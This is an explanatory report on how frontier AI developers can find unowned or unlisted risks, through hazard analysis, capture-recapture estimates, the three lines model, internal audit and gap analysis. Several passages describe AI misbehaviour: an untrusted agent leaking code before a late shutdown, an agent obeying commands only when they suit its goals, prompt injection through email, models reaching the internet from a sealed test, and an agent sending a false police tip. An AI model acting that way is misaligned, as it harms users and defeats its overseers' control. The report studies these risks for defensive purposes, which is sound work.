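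OpenAI's expert testers did something similar when they sensed a problem with GPT-4o that was not in their test plan. But red teamers can only try the attacks they think of, on the parts of the system they can reach. For example, they will not discover by sending messages to an agent that nobody is responsible for its mail filter.

Investigators look for the causes of reported incidents and near misses, then check whether the same causes exist elsewhere. This finds hazards that are certainly possible, including some that nobody would have imagined. But it cannot find anything that has not happened yet or that nobody reported.

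Many events can go unreported. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 211 surgical cases in which trained observers recorded 65 departures from the expected course per 100 operations. Staff reported 7 per 100 on handwritten cards and 1 per 100 in the electronic system. The study did not establish how many of these events were preventable, and the unreported ones may have been mostly minor. AI developers can look for unreported events at lower cost by searching stored transcripts, as Anthropic did when it found the false police tip. This works only if the company keeps logs and someone reads them.

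### How much do the methods miss?

Potts and colleagues tested whether SWIFT and the healthcare version of FMEA would lead people to find the same risks. They ran one workshop with each method, on the same day and for the same warfarin service. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both workshops used the same facilitators and the same map of the service's work.

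Of the 61 risks the SWIFT group listed, 17 had a full match on the FMEA group's list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of the 72 risks the FMEA group listed, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other left whole. The lists also differed on serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of those 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list.

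The researchers also had results from earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and discussions by the service's governance board. The investigations and interviews had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem. Both workshops largely missed this problem because the map covered only work under the service's direct control. The most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services. Neither group mentioned safe needle handling either, although the service takes blood samples.

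The shared map is the most useful part of this study for an AI developer. If two safety teams both work from the product team's diagram, comparing their lists of risks will not reveal what the diagram leaves out.

Teams can differ just as much when they use the same method. At two hospitals in one English NHS trust, separate groups of staff carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The groups also scored the failures so differently that they would have prioritised different problems.

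Shebl and colleagues compared these groups' findings with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the groups had listed, though the percentage is rough because there were so few incidents. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common failure in the reports. Neither group had listed omitted doses, even though trained hospital staff had spent several meetings on how antibiotic treatment could fail.

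It is unclear whether STPA gives a more complete list. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes), but they needed more time. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. In a 2014 review of methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari reported that analysts using STPA had found faults in some systems that they had missed with older methods. These studies are small or qualitative, and none of them involved an AI agent.

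A thorough method is also no help if nobody finishes the analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in hospital care for children and adolescents, followed 19 proposed FMEAs over six months. Staff completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time and three because the person in charge considered the analysis unnecessary, a judgment made without knowing what risks it might have found.

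### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams each list hazards, the overlap between their lists gives some indication of how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose team A lists 40 hazards, team B lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found 20 of team A's 40 hazards, or half. If team B is equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 30 must be half of the total, which is therefore 60. In general:

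estimated total = (team A's hazards × team B's hazards) / shared hazards = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have listed 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 of an estimated 60 remain unfound. A small change in the number of shared hazards would shift the estimated total, to about 67 with 18 shared hazards or about 55 with 22.

Software engineers use this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program or its design. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this history and gives a common variant, the Chapman formula, which adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result. For teams A and B, the formula gives 59.5.

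Potts and colleagues used the Chapman formula on their two workshops. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The groups had found about 110 different risks between them, so roughly 80 were missing from both lists. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. The formula gives about 258 if partial matches don't count and about 150 if they count fully. For the two antibiotic groups, the simple formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which the groups had listed 83.

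All of these estimates assume that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally hard to find. Real teams rarely meet either condition. Suppose an AI system has 100 hazards, and 40 of them concern contracts and staffing. Teams A and B both consist of machine-learning engineers, who have no training in those subjects and never think of them. Team A finds 40 of the other 60 hazards and team B finds 30. If they work independently on those 60, about 20 hazards will appear on both lists. The formula again gives a total of 60. The teams have found about 50 hazards between them, so they believe that they have missed about 10, but they have missed about 50.

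The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases. Suppose 50 of the 100 hazards are obvious, so each team has an 80% chance of finding any one of them, and the other 50 are obscure, with a 20% chance. Each team will find about 50 hazards. Both teams will find about 32 of the obvious ones and 2 of the obscure ones, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Similar training has this effect because it makes the same hazards obvious to both teams, which increases the overlap.

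Teams with deliberately different specialities can produce the opposite error. If one looks mainly at software and the other mainly at staffing, they will find few of the same hazards even if both have done well, and the formula will overestimate the total. Potts and colleagues' estimate could be wrong in either direction, since the groups used different methods but the same map. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the method always needs some assumption that the data cannot test.

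Researchers can check the method by planting defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes a pair of experiments in which Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 known defects into each of four documents before professionals inspected them, so they could compare the estimates with the true number. An AI developer could hide a few known hazards in the description of a system and see how many its reviewers find. This would measure how well they find hazards somebody has already thought of, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

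Shared training tends to hide missing hazards, so the estimate is most useful as a warning. If two similar teams' lists overlap only slightly, the teams have almost certainly missed a lot. If the lists overlap heavily, the teams may have found nearly everything or may share a blind spot, and a team with a different background would be a better test than a third similar one. The same caution applies to AI reviewers. Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is, treating different angles of the audit as separate captures, but lists from a single model are likely to share many blind spots.

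### Applying STPA to frontier AI

Several researchers applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly using public information. Mylius studied a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut the agent down. Mylius started from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and looked for ways the agent might still leak the company's confidential code.

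One unsafe command was a shutdown that came too late. The developers might detect an attempted leak but let the agent continue because the company wants to finish an important project, because they believe extra monitoring is enough, or because the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another scenario, a command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody can confirm that the memory is gone. The gaps are that nobody with enough authority is responsible for the shutdown and nobody has checked that the memory reset works. Tests of the model's abilities would be unlikely to reveal either gap.

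Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. The comparison was an easy test for STPA, because the original sketch did not aim to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts prompts for the last step of STPA, much like HAZOP's guide words. The prompts cover features of AI that engineers may not be used to, such as a system that processes information far faster than the person supervising it, or one that obeys commands only when they suit its own goals. Barrett and colleagues tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete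 list of hazards.

Carlucci and colleagues went furthest in examining how developers divide up responsibility. They used published safety frameworks, company reports and laws to build a model of a typical frontier developer that uses a coding agent internally. They then looked for commands that the documents mention without naming anyone to give them, and found four:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
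- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The documents named someone who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who could reduce that use. Companies may well have assigned these duties without saying so publicly, so outsiders cannot confirm who holds them. A company could check its own records in a day or two.

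Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that an order to stop the agent could come too late because the warning was slow to reach the right person or approval took too long. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring of coding agents took about 30 minutes to review a session. An agent can change a lot of code in that time, and a reviewer may accept the changes before the monitor produces a warning.

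They also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts look for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work. Over some months, a developer might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several controls. A new model can cause a more sudden problem if the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code first and then look to confirm it, instead of judging the code independently.

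These are candidate hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues lacked the internal data to rank them or show that any had occurred. They expect that other analysts would produce a different list from the same documents, much as the antibiotic groups did. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and warn that doing so can affect which scenarios people consider.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI tools that help people analyse hazards. The hazards it describes include an unlogged call to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report that the tool emails out with unresolved errors.

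## Does dividing risk duties into three lines close the gaps?

Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis identified duties that no one at a frontier developer publicly holds, but an analysis can't assign those duties to anyone. Many companies assign them with the three lines model, which divides the work of managing risk among three groups:

- **The first line** is everyone who makes or sells the product. They also manage the risks it creates.
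- **The second line** is specialist staff, for example in risk management or compliance, who help the first line, monitor its work and challenge its decisions.
- **The third line** is internal audit, a unit independent of management that assesses the work of everyone else and reports to the board.

The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which revised it in 2020. The IIA points out that the groups all work at the same time, although the older name, "three lines of defence", suggests a series of barriers. A malicious email, for example, only has to get past the mail filter to reach a customer's invoices. The three departments' job is to make sure that the filter exists and works.

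Nobody is sure where the three-lines model came from, but theories include the military, sport and quality control. In 1999, the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators that sets international standards, suggested a similar approach, and Schuett dates the first explicit mention to about 2003. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, which risk-management failures had helped cause. It was a key part of the Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk, according to the trade-press article *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*. Risk managers complain in the article that the model is too formalised and hard to put into practice.

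### Who would do what at an AI developer?

Schuett proposes a way to apply the model to companies that build AI. The table adds what each group might do about the email agent.

| Group | At an AI developer | Work on the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research and product leads, under the chief scientific officer and the chief technology officer | List the agent's risks, reduce them and report what remains |
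| Second line | Risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer and a chief compliance officer | Provide expertise, question the leads' estimates and ask for evidence |
| Third line | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Test whether the arrangement works and tell the board |

Responsibility for a risk starts with the person who leads a single product or research project and rises through middle managers to an executive. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between executives, because this can dilute it. Such a split can easily happen with prompt injection. If the training team works under the chief scientific officer and the product team under the chief technology officer, both executives are responsible for the risk until someone chooses between them.

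A team's responsibilities, rather than its name, determine which line it belongs to. Lawyers who only write opinions for the product team are in the second line, but they would be in the first if they were themselves responsible for making the product comply with the law.

Schuett observed in 2023 that developers' technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management, and argued that companies should generally avoid giving them the second-line duties of monitoring and challenging the product leads. A company could therefore have several teams working on safety and still have nobody who compares the product leads' lists of risks.

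### How should an unowned risk come to light?

Suppose again that the training team and the product team each expect the other to deal with hidden instructions in email. Schuett describes the groups' duties without giving a procedure, but the duties imply something like this:

1. The board sets the limits on risk and delegates responsibility to executives, who name a lead for each product and research project.
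2. Each lead lists the risks in their area and who is handling them. Next to prompt injection, the training lead writes "product team" and the product lead writes "training team".
3. The risk staff combine the lists into one register, which allows only one owner for each risk. They see that the entries conflict and ask both leads about it.
4. If the leads can't agree, the chief risk officer takes the question to someone with authority over both of them, who names an owner. In this case that might have to be the chief executive.
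5. The risk staff ask the new owner for evidence that a control works, such as test results for the mail filter.
6. Internal auditors choose some risks from the register, interview the owners and test the controls. They report any problems to the board, which can press management to fix them.

The procedure depends mostly on the risk staff combining the lists, because each lead's list looks complete on its own. It also works much better for a risk with no owner than for a risk that nobody has listed. If neither lead has heard of prompt injection, the risk staff have no conflict to notice and would have to know about the attack themselves. Schuett suggests that internal audit could hire a red team to check whether the other groups have found all the relevant risks, but the red team could also miss some.

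Auditors and risk staff also have to talk to each other. The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* reports a survey of more than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals in late 2025. Among those whose organisations had a separate risk management function, 24% said that it did not collaborate with internal audit at all on maintaining the risk register, and 26% said the same about managing incidents. Auditors who never see incident reports lose an easy way to find risks missing from the register.

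### What should internal audit examine?

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means only the independent unit that reports to the board, as Schuett (2024) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. People often use the term for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. Under the governance definition, a developer's red team is not internal audit if it reports to the head of research, however good its tests are.

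The board needs an internal audit unit because many of its members work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them. Schuett adds that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that auditors could examine. The questions about the email agent are illustrations.

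| What auditors examine | A question about the email agent | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Does the model ignore hidden instructions? | Fast, because attackers find new methods | High |
| The systems around it | If the agent forwards invoices to a stranger, will anyone notice and be able to stop it? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who could have delayed the launch, and did they know about the risk? | Slowest | Low |

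The cheapest audit, which covers only governance, can give a false picture. Gomez and colleagues use the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities, which attackers exploited in a large data breach in 2017. Auditors who looked only at governance might have approved the paperwork. An audit of the surrounding systems can establish whether staff would detect an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. Auditing the model can measure that, though it doesn't protect the model from being stolen.

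Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work were off for eleven months on the contractors' platforms. Auditors who tested only how accurately the filters blocked dangerous requests could have approved them throughout that time. To find the omission, they would have had to list every place where people could use the models and check that the filters were running there. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three kinds of audit gives the most durable assurance, though at the highest cost.

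A company also has to decide who will do the auditing. Its own employees know how it works and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but the public may not trust them. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. A young company can change its arrangements as it grows. The British online bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

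Timing audits is harder for AI developers than for most companies. In other industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. A faster, more limited review takes six to eight weeks, which is still up to half the time between releases. More frequent audits also take more time from the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for models and fast-changing systems, particularly after an incident.

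### What does the EU's Code require?

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice resembles the three lines model, with the board's role added as a fourth responsibility. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that a company has presumably met the requirement to define responsibilities if it assigns them as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
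- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run research and product development.
- **Support and monitoring** go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who reports to the board or another independent body and has the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent".

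Smaller companies can do less. For example, their boards can periodically assess risk management themselves instead of appointing an auditor.

The Code allows other arrangements. It includes internal assurance providers, "if available", among the levels of an organisation that should have responsibilities, so a signatory might comply without an internal audit team. A company can also decline to sign and show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

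A company could also follow the Code and still create a gap. The Code assigns risk assessment both to the executives who own the risks and to the executive who monitors them. Unless the company specifies who lists the risks and who checks the list, each side could leave the work to the other.

Commitment 8 also covers culture, since assigning responsibilities is not enough. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks. The commitment applies only to what the Code calls systemic risks, so a developer could still have no one responsible for a risk such as the theft of a customer's invoices.

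### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which had all three lines, lost about $5.5 billion because one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. A committee of the bank's board commissioned the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which drew on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records.

Archegos bet heavily on a few stocks through swaps. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos if the stocks rose, and Archegos paid the bank if they fell. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019, Archegos asked for lower deposits, and the bank cut its standard rate from an average of 20% of the position to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars, so if a $100 million position doubled in value, the original $7.5 million would cover less than 4% of it.

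Two risk units watched Archegos every day. Prime Services Risk, which was part of the business and so in the first line, set the deposits. Credit Risk Management, in the second line, set limits on how much the bank could lose. Each had information the other lacked. The first unit was in regular contact with Archegos, while the second could see the client's cash reserves and internal credit rating.

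The risk systems did identify the problem, and by the second half of 2020 Archegos had exceeded several of its limits. According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking regulator, staff then proposed temporarily raising one limit to $900 million. Senior risk managers approved the increase the day they received the proposal, without hearing about the drawbacks that credit risk staff in Britain had identified. In January 2021, Credit Risk Management lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time proposed raising another limit from $20 million to $50 million. Senior managers thought this unusual but agreed after a brief call.

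On March 8, a committee discussed moving Archegos to deposits that would rise with the risk. Archegos would have had to deposit almost $1.5 billion more at the start. The committee settled for making the change "in the near future" or collecting $250 million by March 15. The bank had made no real progress on the change when Archegos defaulted on March 26.

Ownership was also unclear. Two co-heads each believed the other ran the relevant business, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster*. Senior managers at a large, regulated bank had made the same mistake as in the email agent example. The regulator found "no clear culture of risk ownership in the first line" and fined two of the bank's British companies a total of £87 million.

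Internal audit also found faults in the improvements that the bank had listed after earlier, unrelated problems. The bank had marked some as complete too early, and others didn't work. For example, members of the committee that discussed Archegos did not fully understand their responsibilities.

Credit Suisse's board committee concluded that the bank had risk controls and processes, and that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". The three lines model is mainly a way to make sure that someone knows about a risk and has the job of managing it. Many people at Credit Suisse knew about the risks, and several had the power to demand larger deposits, but the bank's exposure kept growing.

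### Objections and replies

Schuett reviews the main criticisms of the three lines model, and the Archegos case illustrates most of them.

One criticism of the model is that first-line staff have the wrong incentives, because they profit from the activities whose risks they should limit. Credit Suisse's contracts allowed it to demand more money from Archegos, but its staff apparently never intended to do so because they feared alienating the client. The lead of an AI product may face similar pressure shortly before a launch. Defenders of the model can reply that this is why companies need risk staff with different incentives, and why the Code keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development. Companies can also change how they reward product leads. But risk staff who can only object will not stop a launch that everyone else wants.

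A related worry is that the risk staff who challenge decisions are not independent enough. They are part of management, and the IIA accepts that they are never fully independent of it. At Credit Suisse, the head of Prime Services Risk died in early 2020, and the replacement had spent several years in a sales and marketing role covering Archegos. Internal audit is meant to solve this problem, since the board hires and fires the head of audit.

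In practice, auditors often take on other duties. In the IIA's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit had at least some second-line responsibilities, most often for risk management. Someone who helped write the risk register is a poor judge of whether it is complete. The IIA says auditors should not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. 80% of the survey's respondents saw no shared duties that threatened internal audit's independence, but many of them were judging their own work.

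Critics also doubt that risk staff and auditors know enough to challenge the experts. Fortune (2021) reported that Credit Suisse's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, saw the loss of experienced people in both the first and second lines as a contributing factor, though not the main one. AI developers could find this harder than banks do, because the people who understand a new model best are usually those building it. Developers could hire outside specialists or recruit auditors from their safety teams, but Gomez and colleagues warn that recruits from the safety teams should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

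Even capable risk staff can act only on the information they have, and they may not realise that they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Internal auditors' right to see any records and talk to any employee helps with this problem if the information exists. It would not have helped with the Anthropic employee whose use of AI agents the company was not logging. Auditors may also find the information too late, a common complaint about them in other industries.

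The most basic criticism is that dividing up responsibility weakens it. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who studied the model in finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the IIA's survey, some respondents described colleagues who relied on audit to catch their mistakes. Under the model, however, the first line is always responsible for managing the risk, and the others only help and check. Credit Suisse's confused co-heads were therefore not following the model properly. That defence is fair, but an AI developer may also fail to follow it properly, since it will probably have less experience with the model than Credit Suisse had.

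Adding more groups could make the confusion worse. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warns that in-between lines, such as "1.5" or "1B", can dilute or fragment responsibility. Prime Services Risk, a risk unit inside the business, was arguably one of these. Some critics would add regulators and external auditors as a fourth line. Schuett mentions the counterargument that this would make the model too complicated. A fourth line also would not have made clear which of the two co-heads was in charge.

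### What have studies measured?

Surveys show the model is common. In 2015, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed it, although the survey excluded people who had not heard of the model. Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues (2020), in *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model*, surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Schuett reports that 88% of them had implemented it, and 96% of those at financial institutions. In the IIA's 2025 survey, the figure was 72%. These surveys don't show whether the model works, since companies may adopt it because regulators or auditors expect them to.

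Adopting the three lines model does not guarantee that the groups cooperate. Bantleon and colleagues found that the extent of coordination problems varied greatly, depending partly on which other function internal audit was working with. In the IIA's survey, people at organisations with a separate risk function most often blamed a lack of resources or competing priorities (40%) for limiting its collaboration with internal audit. Only 18% mentioned unclear roles, the problem the model most directly addresses. Asked about the benefits of coordination between the second and third lines, respondents most often cited better risk coverage (28%). That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of people who do this work for a living, not a comparison of gaps before and after coordination.

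Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the whole model reduces risk and found none. Such studies are hard to do because researchers can't randomly assign companies to adopt the model, and companies implement it in very different ways. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results, but financial results don't measure safety. The IIA's 2025 survey is more recent than Schuett's review, but it relies on opinions and doesn't show whether the model reduces risk.

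There is more evidence about the individual lines than about the three-line division as a whole. One study surveyed heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within a company removes many differences between companies, but perceived risk can fall because an audit reassured people. Auditors also tend to choose riskier units, where there is more room for improvement.

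The best numbers come from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They combined six facts about each one into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
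- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They then measured each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across banks. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical method. At those rates, the average fall on a very bad day would be about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The effect is modest, but it could matter a lot to a bank close to failure.

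Stronger risk management may not have caused the difference. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its chief risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this idea, since the banks with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards. To reduce the problem, they compared each bank with itself in other years, which gave the figure of 13.2%. This accounts for lasting differences in caution between banks, but not for a bank becoming more cautious over time. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result.

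Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. By the time of the crisis, the differences in banks' index scores came mostly from how senior and well paid the officer was and how active and experienced the board's committee was. This suggests that an AI developer will gain little from appointing a chief risk officer whom product leads can ignore.

The study is limited evidence on this question because it measured losses to a bank's shareholders, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on people outside the company. It also tested the strength of risk management and board oversight, not the three lines model as a whole, and did not examine internal audit.

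### Which AI developers have these functions?

In 2023, Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit functions, citing filings by Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. However, none mentioned the three lines model in their filings, and their auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller research companies usually had no internal audit team and no dedicated risk management team. Schuett named OpenAI as an exception because its new Preparedness team counted as a risk management team, though not as internal audit. Schuett advised the big companies to assign some of their existing auditors to AI, while the research companies would first have to appoint at least one auditor.

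Gomez and colleagues described a similar situation in December 2025, when developers were paying for outside checks on particular questions. METR tested models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tested them for deception, and Irregular tested how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Companies also obtained certificates for their information security. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about governance, organisational controls or whether companies were following their own safety frameworks. The checks also didn't cover most of the risks from using a model inside the company before its release.

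## How is a gap analysis carried out, step by step?

Most outside checks on frontier AI developers are narrow, such as testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. To find gaps in its own risk coverage, a developer needs a gap analysis, which systematically compares the safety work it does with the work it should be doing. The basis for comparison can be a standard, a law or a list of hazards.

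### Standards and hazard lists as yardsticks

NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes a simple version of the first kind. It is part of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company writes a "current profile" of how it manages AI risks and a "target profile" of the results it wants, then plans how to close the gaps between them. The company sets the target itself, so a company with modest goals will find few gaps. NIST prescribes no template, but *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises companies to state what is out of scope and whether a profile is current or target. Without that label, a reader could mistake what a company plans to do for what it already does.

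In December, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, which replaces "AI" in the title with "SI", for super intelligence. The draft keeps the core recommendations, according to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026).

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) points out that risk management is only one component of it, so meeting the standard is weak evidence that a company has dealt with any particular hazard. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the work of a frontier developer. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework the Code requires should cover models in development, on the market and in use. But the Code's safety chapter covers only systemic risks, so comparing a company's practices with it will not reveal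 gaps in how the company covers smaller risks.

Standards can also omit things that matter particularly for AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, although some developers' safety frameworks do. Standards also emphasize that risk management needs enough resources, but most of the safety frameworks are vague about this. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so if a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, about 17 will come out between reviews.

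A list of hazards leads to more concrete questions. A company that can truthfully say it has a process for assessing risks may still be unable to say how it would prevent its agent from sending the police a false tip. However, a hazard list can miss duties that do not belong to any one hazard, such as protecting whistleblowers or giving the board independent information. It also omits any hazard that the methods for finding unlisted risks did not find.

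A developer can use both kinds of comparison together, checking its organisation against a standard and its products against a hazard list. If it has to satisfy several sets of rules, it can start from a combined reference such as METR's example framework, which draws on the Code, California's SB 53 and elements common to companies' policies.

### Setting up the table

The following procedure combines NIST's comparison with methods that auditors use:

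1. Fix the scope and choose the yardstick.
2. List the systems, the stages of their life cycle, the existing controls and the owners.
3. Make a table with a row for each risk and a column for each stage.
4. Test the controls instead of trusting the documents.
5. Classify each empty or weak cell.
6. Rank the gaps by severity and exposure.
7. Record an owner, a remedy and a deadline for each gap.

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that browses the web for its customers. Five teams share the work: training, testing, product, security and misuse. An analyst from the risk staff leads the gap analysis, which checks the company's risk coverage against a list of eight hazards.

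The analyst first decides what the system includes. The company rents its test environments from a supplier, so an analyst could easily leave them out. HM Treasury's *Assurance frameworks* (2012), a guide for British government departments, recommends similar oversight and reporting for outsourced services as for in-house ones. Anthropic's experience with Irregular is a good reason to follow that advice, because models reached the live internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

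Next, the analyst collects the five teams' risk registers. Large organisations have to do this on several levels, and *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, explains how lower-level registers can feed into one enterprise-wide risk profile. The registers will probably not list every control. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracing how a risk could lead to harm and noting each point where something could interrupt it. For a cyberattack that uses an AI model, those points include tests of the model's hacking ability, filters on its answers, monitoring after release and the incident response team. They also include the decision to release the model, which an engineer listing software controls might forget.

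The analyst chooses four stages: training, testing, internal use by employees and public use. Eight risks and four stages make 32 cells. For each cell, the analyst checks whether there is a documented control, whether it has a single named owner and whether anyone has tested it in the past six months.

### Testing the controls

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A well-designed control would work if people used it as intended, but they may not. For example, Anthropic's filters to block work on biological weapons were off on the contractors' platforms.

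Interviews are the easiest test to run. The analyst can ask the owner of a control when it last failed, how they found out, and whether they have the authority to stop the agent. If the owner cannot remember any failure, the control may be very good, or the owner may have no way of noticing when it fails.

In a walk-through, the analyst follows a single case from start to finish. The company's rules require a customer to approve every purchase, so the analyst could ask the agent to buy a kettle, watch the approval request appear, refuse it and check that no order goes through. Repeating this with a magazine subscription might reveal that the agent doesn't count a free trial as a purchase, even though the customer will start paying in a month.

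Sampling shows how often a control fails. The analyst picks past purchases at random and looks for a record of approval. Suppose 5% of purchases in fact have no approval. The chance that a sample of 25 contains none of these is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 28%, so a clean sample of that size is not very reassuring. In general, if a control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* cases is:

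1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a control fails on 5% of purchases, the analyst needs to check 59 purchases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on 1%, the analyst needs to check about 300. Sampling is therefore a poor way to test controls against rare attacks, so someone has to stage an attack and see whether the controls stop it.

Thorough testing takes a long time. An illustrative audit plan from Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 days for checking tests of dangerous cyber capabilities, 100 for a safety filter and 80 for incident response. A company could not spend that long on every cell, so it makes sense to interview the owners of all the controls and save the longer tests for the severe risks.

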